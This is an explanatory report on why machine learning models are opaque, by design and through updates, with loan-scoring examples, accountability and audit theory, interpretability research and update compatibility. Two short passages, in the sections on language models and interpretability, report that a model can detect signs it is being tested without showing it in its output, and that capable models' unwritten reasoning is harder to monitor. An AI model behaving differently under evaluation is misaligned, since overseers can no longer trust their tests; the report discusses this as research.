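# Opacity in machine learning models, by design and through updates, and what expert auditors can do about it

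## What does it mean for a machine learning model to be opaque?

A machine learning model is a computer program whose rules come from examples rather than from a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, employers use them to screen job candidates, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk. The large language models that produce the text in chatbots are also machine learning models. A model is opaque to someone who cannot learn what they need to know about it from the information they have or could get. It may be opaque because of how its developers built it, and it can become opaque again each time they change it. In both cases, the people responsible for a decision, or affected by it, may have no good explanation for it.

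### A model that scores loans

Imagine a bank that wants to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, meaning to stop repaying. It has records of past loans, with what it knew about each borrower at the time and what happened afterwards. A very simple model might use only two facts: *m*, the number of payments the applicant has recently missed, and *d*, the share of income that already goes on debt. It combines them into a score *z* and turns the score into a probability of default *p*:

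z = −4 + 0.9m + 3d

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model's parameters, −4, 0.9 and 3, came from training rather than from anyone at the bank. The training program starts from arbitrary values, compares the resulting estimates with what past borrowers did, adjusts each value in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. For an applicant with two missed payments and 40 per cent of income going on debt, z is −1 and p is about 27 per cent. The bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent, so it refuses this applicant.

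The 20 per cent cut-off is part of the system around the model, not a parameter of the model itself. The bank could lower it, and refuse many more people, without changing the model.

A year later the bank's customers have changed and the estimates have become less accurate. The bank can retrain the model by running the training again with newer records, or fine-tune it by adjusting the existing parameters on a smaller batch of new data. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, counts both as updating. Each produces a new version, which is a fixed set of parameters that the bank uses. Suppose the weight on missed payments drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in version 2 and the other two numbers stay the same. The same applicant, with the same debts and two missed payments, now scores about 14 per cent and gets the loan.

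With three parameters, anyone who can follow the arithmetic can see that missed payments now count for less. Many real models are far bigger. The bank might instead use a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units that pass their results to the next layer. Such a network can have hundreds of layers and millions of weights, as Busuioc (2020) notes in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*. An update can change every weight slightly.

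### Opaque to whom, and for what

The best-known definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the ones that bear on whether X is entitled to trust the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X, given the kind of being X is, could not know them all. An afternoon's reading may remove the first, weaker kind of opacity for a bank programmer who has not yet opened the file, but no amount of reading would remove essential opacity.

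On this definition, it makes no sense to call a model opaque without saying to whom and when. The time matters more for a model with versions than it did for Humphreys's simulations, since an analyst who knew version 1 thoroughly may know little about version 2 when it goes live. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step that another finds trivial.

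The weak point is the word "all", which, taken strictly, makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone, including the decisions of the loan officers the model replaced. Humphreys saw this and noted in a footnote that readers could construct their own notion of partial opacity. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) offers a more useful fix. Someone who asks why a bank rejected their credit card application wants a justification, which is more than a causal story but much less than a complete one. How much justification we expect depends on the stakes.

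A definition of opacity therefore has to include the purpose as well as the person, because the same model can be clear enough for one purpose and far too opaque for another. A loan applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, while a loan officer needs to know when to distrust the score. The developer may want to know why errors rose in the spring, and a regulator may want to establish whether the model puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage.

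### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill in the person looking, and a mismatch between how machine learning models work at scale and how people reason. Most later writers have started from this scheme.

Suppose the bank had used the three-parameter model for the refused applicant, and told the applicant only that the system had decided. This opacity comes from secrecy, and the bank can remove it by publishing the formula. The applicant may still not understand the formula, having never seen an exponential. Some training or a friend with a statistics degree can resolve this second source of opacity, after which nothing relevant about the calculation remains hidden.

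Now suppose that the bank used the large network and published every parameter. The applicant could hire the best engineer available, who could reproduce the 27 per cent exactly and still be unable to say, in terms a person could weigh, what about this applicant produced it. During training, the network learned to combine hundreds of facts about each borrower into intermediate quantities, which need not match any concept a credit officer uses. Humphreys later called this feature of neural networks "representational opacity", as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers have full access to the training process and may still not understand how the network learns. This is good evidence that restricted access is not the whole problem.

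Lawyers divide opacity in much the same way, according to what a court could do about it. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Loomis could see the score, but the company treated the method behind it as a trade secret. Chesterman holds that a court order can deal with this proprietary opacity and that expert witnesses can deal with mere complexity. Models that are "naturally" opaque, in his view, require new forms of explanation, or an admission that some decisions should not be left to a machine.

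The third source is easy to overstate. Cofone observes in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that a model can be hard to explain fully and still be open to a great deal of scrutiny, since its developers can say what data went in, how they tested it and how often it errs. Cofone's example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed against a denial of coverage won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the success rate of appeals doesn't show how often the tool was wrong overall. It was still ample reason to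 investigate, and obtaining it didn't require access to the tool's code.

Müller instead classifies opacity by who lacks the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when only the person affected lacks them and the institution could find them out, "standard" when the experts lack them too, and "deep" when the experts could not find them even with their best efforts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's list to six forms and mainly distinguishes systems that stay the same under scrutiny from systems that adapt to it. It places complexity on the more tractable side of that distinction, among the problems that better information or better-designed oversight can ease. Chesterman is more pessimistic about complexity. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, because an overseer can learn a lot about a complex model without being able to explain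 any of its outputs.

The most important distinction for this report is between inherent and evolving opacity. *Inherent opacity* comes from the model's design and remains even after full disclosure. The bank could hand over every parameter of its network, and still no one could say why this applicant scored 27 per cent. *Evolving opacity* arises or grows as people update the model or the system around it. For example, the network might refuse an applicant in March and accept the same applicant, with the same details, after retraining in April, and no one could say what made the difference. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where a model's users cannot understand how or why an update changed the way it reasons or behaves. Burrell's first two sources can also contribute to evolving opacity, as when a bank changes its model without telling anyone.

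### What accountability requires

Opacity matters beyond philosophy and engineering because someone has to answer for what models do. People use "accountability" for almost any good quality in an institution. Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a supervisory agency. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. They only have to be possible, but Bovens argues that without that possibility there is only a non-committal provision of information.

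Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. A bank could post its entire model online and never answer to anyone in particular. The forum it answers to also does not have to be the general public. The philosopher Paul de Laat has argued that full disclosure should go to oversight bodies and normally not to the public.

In the loan case, the actor is the bank, or the company that sold it the model, and the forum might be a financial regulator. The model is neither actor nor forum, and Busuioc, who applied Bovens's scheme to machine learning in public agencies, insists that responsibility stays with the people who build, buy and use these systems. When an official or a loan officer makes the final decision, the explanation has to cover both how the model reached its output and what that person did with it.

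Opacity first makes it harder for the actor to supply information. If the bank bought its model from a vendor that keeps the workings a trade secret, the bank may be unable to inform the regulator even if it wants to. Justification is harder still, because "The network gave 27 per cent" is true but gives no reason that the regulator could accept or reject. A regulator without technical staff will also struggle to ask the right questions, so Burrell's second source of opacity affects the forum too.

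Opacity is less of an obstacle at the stage of judgement. A regulator can compare approval rates across groups, or count the defaults among applicants the model rated safe, and can condemn the results without understanding the network. Its position is much weaker if it must establish whether the bank relied on a forbidden reason. Imposing consequences requires the least understanding, since a legislature can simply attach a fine to a bad outcome. But a regulator that cannot tell what went wrong will have trouble ordering the bank to fix it.

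Updates add another difficulty, because accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective. By the time the regulator asks about the March refusal, the bank may be running April's version. Unless the bank kept the old parameters and a record of the cut-off then in force, the regulator cannot examine what produced the refusal.

### Audits and the people who carry them out

Regulators seldom examine a model without help, and applicants almost never can. An audit is a structured check of a model, system or organisation against stated claims or standards, ending in a reported conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for inspecting the companies that build the most capable AI systems, adds that auditors must be qualified and must work from evidence. An auditor can check a bank's claim that its model treats men and women alike, but cannot check the claim "Our AI is responsible" until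 someone specifies what would count against it.

Access to the bank's files overcomes the secrecy, and the right training overcomes the lack of skill, but neither removes the mismatch between the network and human reasoning. How much an expert auditor can achieve is therefore an open question.

Much depends on whom the auditor works for. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts auditors by their tie to the organisation under examination:

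- First-party auditors are its own staff. Amazon's internal reviewers found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and the company abandoned it, as the press reported in 2018.
- Second-party auditors are contractors. The hiring-software companies pymetrics and HireVue each engaged one.
- Third-party auditors have no contract with the organisation at all. The best-known case is that of the journalists at ProPublica, who showed that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

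Auditors who are closer to the company that runs a system get more access to it but tend to make less of what they find public. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, a co-author of the survey, said that internal teams do not tell the public what they find, that contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and that the independent auditors who do publish have the least access to the system.

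Labels for auditors are used inconsistently. When pymetrics presented its audit as "third-party", many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. *Frontier AI Auditing* also uses "third-party" for auditors who may be paid by the audited company, though it recommends urgently exploring other ways to pay them. The draft auditing guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) define a second-party audit as one that an organisation conducts on its own suppliers, such as a bank auditing its software vendor. An outside auditor, in the strict sense, is a qualified person or body independent of both the model's developer and its user.

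Even such an auditor usually cannot punish anyone. Bovens notes that public audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements but must leave enforcement to parliament. The auditor of a loan model likewise needs a regulator, a court or at least an attentive public to read the report. HireVue, however, made its auditor's final report available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

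## Why are some models opaque by design?

The bank's large network is harder to read than its three-parameter loan model, although both are produced by the same kind of training. Building the model up in stages shows what a reader can no longer understand at each stage.

### From one tree to a network

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests. The training program tries every available test on the past loans, keeps the one that best separates borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid, and repeats the search within each group. Suppose the bank stops after three splits and gets four groups:

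- Two or more missed payments, more than 35 per cent of income going on debt: 30 per cent risk of default.
- Two or more missed payments, 35 per cent or less going on debt: 15 per cent.
- Fewer than two missed payments, under a year in the current job: 12 per cent.
- Fewer than two missed payments, a year or more in the job: 4 per cent.

The applicant with two missed payments and 40 per cent of income going on debt falls in the 30 per cent group, and the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent. Anyone reading the tree can see why the applicant was refused and what would change the decision. Paying the debt down to 35 per cent of income would lower the estimate to 15 per cent, and the applicant would get the loan. But the tree is crude because it can give only four estimates and treats two missed payments the same as nine.

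Combining many trees usually gives better predictions. In *bagging*, the program draws a fresh random sample of the loan records for each tree, trains perhaps 500 trees and averages their estimates. Each tree is as readable as before, but the applicant's estimate is now an average of 500 numbers that come from 1,000 tests, and the tests that matter differ from tree to tree. The bank can no longer give one reason for the refusal, or one threshold the applicant should get under.

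*Boosting* produces models that are harder to interpret. The program trains the trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Tree 212 therefore holds a small correction to the total of the first 211, rather than an estimate of anyone's risk of default, and means almost nothing alone. But every test in every tree concerns a fact on the application form, so an analyst can still count how often the trees use missed payments, or change that entry and run the model again.

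In a neural network, the values calculated between input and output also lose their link to the questions on the application form. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer works on these outputs, and no one specified what any of them should stand for. You also can't follow an applicant down a single branch, as in a decision tree, because many units each contribute a little to every estimate. The philosopher Sullivan observes in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that it may be possible in theory to document the path from input to output. But the document often doesn't help, because it can be too complex to follow and need not show how the parts relate.

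### One unit, two meanings

A tiny example shows why the totals can be hard to interpret. Suppose a network has to keep track of three facts about an applicant, each recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no: a recent house move (*a*), a payday loan (*b*) and self-employment (*c*). It has only two units to do it with:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a + c

If h₁ is 1, the applicant has moved house or taken a payday loan, two unrelated facts that the unit's value doesn't distinguish. Reading both units together helps. A house move alone gives (1, 1), a payday loan alone gives (1, 0) and self-employment alone gives (0, 1). But a self-employed applicant with a payday loan also gives (1, 1), so the later layers cannot distinguish this person from someone who has only moved house. If few applicants in the training data are both self-employed and have a payday loan, the confusion causes few errors, and training does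 little to separate the two cases.

Researchers call a unit like h₁ *polysemantic*, and they call packing more features into a network than it has units *superposition*. Anyone can write out all eight combinations of three facts, but doing the same for hundreds of facts and thousands of units is hopeless. Researchers now disagree about how far large networks pack features in this way.

### Which property is to blame?

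Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, has tried to explain what makes deep neural networks opaque. He first distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has *inference opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has *training opacity* when they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters. Similarly, a doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or to symptoms that match those of past patients who had cancer.

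Writers have attributed opacity to five properties. Søgaard tests a property by adding it to a readable model and checking whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network would prove little, since the other properties may keep the network opaque. The readable models are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier combines a separate probability for each fact, such as the probability that a defaulter has missed a payment.

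| Property | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? | Søgaard's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No | No one can hold a million nested conditions in mind, but each probability in a huge Naive Bayes model is still easy to calculate from the data |
| Continuity: values on a sliding scale | No | No | Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and is readable when small |
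| Nonlinearity: the effect of an input is not a fixed multiple of it | No | No | Small trees are nonlinear, and so are simple tax systems with thresholds |
| Instrumentality: internal quantities with no set meaning | No | No | Scientists often lump variables together, as momentum combines mass and velocity |
| Incrementality: training on small batches in sequence | No | Yes | The order of the batches can change the result, and developers often keep no record of it |

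There is a neat argument that incrementality has no bearing on inference opacity. Training starts from random parameters, which have a minute chance of exactly matching those of a finished network. That untrained network would be just as hard to read as the trained one, so training history cannot be what makes the trained one hard to read.

By contrast, even a network with two parameters can have training opacity, because training may have adjusted each parameter using thousands of records in an order that no one wrote down. Søgaard exempts algorithms that are guaranteed to reach the same result whatever the order. The three-parameter loan model is normally exempt, since its error has a single lowest point and training reaches it from any starting point if run long enough. Large networks have no such guarantee.

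Søgaard suggests that no small model has inference opacity, but admits to having no proof that size is its only source. The test finds only properties that are enough to cause opacity, so it can miss properties that merely make it worse. Søgaard treats the objection that hidden units mix too many inputs to have a meaning as a point about size. Yet an analyst can say more about a boosted set of trees than about a network with equally many parameters, because the trees' tests still refer to missed payments and debt. Missing labels do seem to make a model harder to understand, even if only slightly when the model is small.

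If a network is opaque mainly because of its size, making it linear or rounding its values won't solve the problem. Someone has to replace it with a smaller model, and the smaller the replacement, the more it leaves out or gets wrong about the original. Pruning 95% of the parameters from a network of a million still leaves 50,000, far too many to read. Training opacity needs a different remedy, a full record of the training, which matters more once the bank starts retraining.

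Søgaard also compares the network's opacity with that of human judgement. A doctor who happens to have seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows may diagnose it in the next such patient without knowing why. Anyone with a network's parameters can inspect every step of its calculation, which no one can do with the doctor's thinking. This is a fair objection to treating human decisions as the transparent alternative, but it is less comforting to a refused loan applicant, who can at least ask a loan officer for reasons and dispute them.

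### Does the bank need an opaque model at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people often accept this opacity without gaining accuracy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or payment history, readable models often predict about as well as complicated ones. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, the program whose risk score the judge cited when sentencing Eric Loomis. A list of three rules found by a computer search was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Readers can object to the use of sex in the first rule only because they can see the rule.

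Rudin also argues against keeping the opaque model and attaching an explanation to it. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the applicant cannot know whether theirs is one of them.

For loans, bail and much of hiring, I would put the burden of proof where Rudin does, on whoever wants the opaque model.

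The accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models is often small for such tables of facts, and the bank can measure it before choosing. Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that explain an output by showing similar patches from training pictures, though a network still computes the similarity.

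Large language models have no readable substitute. No list of rules or small decision tree can summarise a medical record or draft a letter, so Rudin's comparison between opaque and readable models can't be made for these tasks. Her argument still applies to tasks that simpler models can do, such as scoring loan applicants. A bank that uses a chatbot for this takes on opacity it could have avoided.

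Joshua Kroll, also a computer scientist, argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that people can always understand a system at a higher level than its internal mechanism, through its purpose and design and through its inputs, outputs and results. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it fit for that use and can be asked why. Kroll concludes that policy should never accept that some systems are necessarily inscrutable.

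The nH Predict case supports this. Cofone cites a press investigation which found that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the tool's predictions. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. Cofone also recommends asking what a system optimises for, because predicting the *cost* of care is different from predicting the *need* for it. None of these findings or questions requires inspecting the model's parameters.

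Sullivan explains why evidence from outside a model sometimes matters more than its internals. She compares a network that classifies moles as melanoma or harmless with one that is said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The two are about equally opaque, but doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous. The supposed link between faces and orientation is scientifically controversial, and wrongly accepting it could do grave harm. More independent research would do more to settle whether to trust either model than inspecting its units would. Outside evidence also showed that the melanoma model is accurate only on white skin, which is a serious limitation.

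Kroll's argument is harder to sustain for language models. Their developers can answer for choosing the training data, deciding which behaviour to reward and judging the test results good enough for release. But no one can list everything people will do with a chatbot, whereas a loan model has one purpose, so a bank or hospital that adopts a chatbot has to judge its fitness again for each use. Testing also covers less, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests and a model may detect signs that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports internal evidence of such detection in Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, in cases where its written output showed no sign of it.

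Kroll is right that opacity does not excuse a developer who cannot say what a model is for or how it performed. But inference opacity would remain even with complete records of the model's design and testing, because those records would not explain any individual refusal.

### How much of a large model can researchers explain?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reduce inference opacity directly by working out what the parts of a trained network do and how they combine. One famous obstacle was a neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It looked like a real case of h₁. Many researchers concluded that superposition had made the neurons impossible to interpret, and trained a second model, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent the network's activity as a longer list of features, each with one meaning.

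In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people behind the early evidence, declared it a mistake. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have an understandable function, and that those that seem jumbled usually developed in sensible steps. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute.

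A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the more recent Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

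*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a partly similar result by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

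That helps anyone who wants to know what a neuron does, but the difficulty with h₁ remains, because someone who sees only that this neuron is active still cannot tell whether the subject is passwords or scripture. Shone and Dunlap also find that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so even a correct reading of one neuron rarely explains an answer.

*Media Monitor* gives two sceptical reactions to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a top model works. Hilton's figure need not contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent. A person can label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together, which is what inference opacity concerns.

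A plausible label can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion. Similarly, several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random and which have therefore learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is, as they would with any other statistical estimate.

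Two leading laboratories have adopted less ambitious goals for interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team's long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

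Part of the reason is that overseers are losing an easier way to see how language models work. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it, but less of that reasoning is visible in some more capable models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

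Researchers have had more success translating parts of a model's internal activity into words than explaining the whole. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of the model under study to turn a list of internal values into a written description, and another copy to rebuild the values from the description alone. If the rebuilt values come close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, but they did become more informative as it went on, and the researchers checked their case studies by other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a lighter tool, the J++ lens, which reads out concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring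 on tools that put internal activity into words, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026) describes a survey by Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and collaborators that proposes judging an explanation by its accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and ease of understanding. Written descriptions of a model's internal activity are easy to understand and partly testable, but they are much further from being complete. If a language model advised a loan officer to refuse someone, an expert with these tools might find that the applicant's neighbourhood was among the concepts active at the time, but it would be far harder to show that nothing else had swayed the decision.

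## How do updates and retraining make a model harder to understand?

An explanation of a model applies to only one version of it. Even if researchers one day explained every output of the bank's large network, the bank would need new explanations after the next retraining. It could avoid this by never changing the network, but models that aren't updated usually perform worse over time.

### Why developers don't leave models alone

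The main cause is *dataset shift*, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is now used on, which lowers its performance. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a case at the University of Michigan Hospital, which was using a model from the software company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's parameters had not changed, but the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was giving false alerts, so the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

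Shifts smaller than a pandemic are easy to miss, and Hatherley gives some hypothetical examples. A hospital's new records software might store the same facts in a format that the model misreads. Wealthier people might move into a poor district, so that its hospital treats different diseases. Or a celebrity might announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to come in and ask about it.

Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy, though not always the right one. If the records software caused the problem, the hospital could convert the records back to the old format instead of retraining the model.

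Hatherley distinguishes three updating regimes. Under *conventional* updating, a hospital learns of a problem from its doctors or an occasional technical check, gathers some new data and issues a new version. It barely monitors performance between updates. Under *dynamic* updating, the hospital monitors performance constantly, but its staff still collect data when they need it and release updates one by one. Under *continuous* updating, the hospital routinely feeds new patient records back into training, both to improve the model and to stop it declining.

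A conventionally updated sepsis model may give bad alerts for months before anyone notices, but its versions are few and easy to tell apart. A continuously updated model should adapt sooner, but it may change from one day to the next, and a hospital that doesn't store copies will soon be unable to tell which version produced a given patient's alerts.

Users also can't assume that the latest version is the best. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes lowered a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already served worst.

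### When nobody can say what changed

When the bank retrained its three-parameter model, the applicant's estimated risk fell from 27 to 14 per cent, and anyone could trace the drop to the lower weight on missed payments. If retraining the large network changed the estimate by the same amount, no one could trace the cause in this way.

*Update opacity*, as Hatherley defines it, occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, its current version gives a different output than a previous version did for the same input.

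Hatherley treats update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity and bases the wording of its definition on Søgaard's definition of the broader term. Inference opacity concerns a single version of a model, as when nobody can say why the network puts a loan applicant at 14 per cent. Update opacity is when nobody can say why an update changed that estimate from 27 per cent in March to 14 per cent in April. Most explanation tools describe only the current version. Such a tool might report that income counted most in April's estimate, but income may have counted most in March too, so the report wouldn't tell a loan officer what changed.

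Removing inference opacity would remove much of update opacity, but not all of it, because asking why an estimate changed can mean asking about the model or about its training data. If experts could fully explain both versions of the network, they could compare the explanations and say what in the new version produces the lower estimate. They might still not know what in the new loan records led training to that result, which is closer to training opacity. This question remains open even for the three-parameter model, since experts can't tell from the new weight of 0.5 whether missed payments have become a weaker warning sign or the new records simply come from a different kind of borrower. Conversely, an analyst can sometimes describe a change without being able to explain either version, for instance by finding that only self-employed applicants' estimates moved.

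The users who knew the old version best can lose the most understanding when a model is updated. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic model and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, a second patient arrives with the same symptoms and relevant history, and the model gives a different diagnosis. The doctor has to decide which version to believe but can't examine the reasons for the change. A colleague who changed their mind could at least answer questions about it. Tired or busy doctors may just assume the newer output is better.

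The same conflict can arise between two copies of a model on the same day. If two hospitals buy the diagnostic model and each retrains it on its own patients' data, a doctor who works at both could enter identical details and get two different diagnoses. Hatherley calls this *synchronic variation*, and calls change in one copy over time *diachronic evolution*. Synchronic variation happens only if the hospitals update their copies separately, using different data or the same data in a different order. A regulator that has examined one hospital's copy may know little about the other's, although both have the same product name.

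### New errors and a better average

Accuracy figures don't reveal how much an update has disturbed. Suppose the old version of a model is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and the new version is right on 930. Of the 900 cases that the old version got right, the new one gets 850 right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define the *compatibility score* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

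C = 850 / 900 ≈ 0.944

The new version corrects 80 of the old version's 100 errors but makes 50 new ones, so it is more accurate, with 70 errors in total. Most of those errors are in cases that the old version got right, where users had good reason to rely on the model.

With these accuracy figures, the score could have ranged from 0.922, if all 70 errors were new, to 1, if none were. Two models with unrelated errors would score 0.93 on average. The actual score of 0.944 is only slightly higher, so knowing where the old version was reliable hardly helps predict where the new one will be.

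Bansal and colleagues tested what this does to people who work with a model. They hired workers online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin helped them check 150 objects for defects. Workers who accepted Marvin's verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead compute the answer themselves, which was always right but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so accepting every verdict also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

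After 75 objects, the researchers switched to a version of Marvin that was right 85 per cent of the time. For one group of workers, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might still fail on small blue squares but get the other blue squares right. These workers did better than workers who had no update. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects where Marvin had been reliable. These workers did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, and they recovered only as they learned the new pattern of errors.

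The experiment is old, and its setting was artificial. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule that workers could learn in a short game, but the errors of real models seldom do. A doctor who never worked out where the old version failed has less to unlearn after an update. The experiment still shows that a more accurate model can make the people using it less accurate, at least for a while.

Bansal and colleagues also trained models on real records, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. For credit risk, the larger data set improved the predictions, but the compatibility score was only 0.66 for logistic regression, the type of formula the bank's three-parameter model uses, and 0.63 for a small neural network. Updating a readable model can evidently upset users' expectations too, although someone can look up what changed. Going from 200 cases to 5,000 is a much bigger step than most updates,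 so routine retraining probably does less damage.

Developers can train for compatibility directly. Training normally minimises a measure of error, L. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

L_c = L + λD

Here D is the new version's error measured only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily D counts. In their tests, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, and a heavy one reduced it more. Hatherley also points out that nobody can calculate a compatibility score without knowing the right answers. Sepsis, for example, has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test.

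### Who gets to know about a change

A compatibility score measures how many correct answers an update lost, but it doesn't show why, and most users never see the score. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) focuses on the second problem. It describes update opacity as a failure of access, in which users don't get usable information about changes that affect whether they should rely on a system. To "say why" an output changed, in the paper's sense, a user must understand enough to identify the main basis of the change, tell others about it and act on it, but doesn't need a complete causal explanation.

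They give three causes of this failure. The information may not exist in a usable form, perhaps because nobody logged the update or kept the old version. It may exist but be inaccessible to the doctor, in technical files or another department. Or the doctor may have it but be unable to use it, because it is too technical, too abstract or too long to read while a patient needs urgent care.

This restatement makes the problem more practical, since a hospital can keep better records, pass them on and write them for doctors. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for what to disclose and to whom, because telling everyone about every change would make the important ones hard to notice. But the restatement also makes it easier to overlook the case Hatherley started from. A developer might log every step of retraining and still be unable to say why the model now diagnoses some patients differently,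 so giving the doctor better access to the logs would not explain the change.

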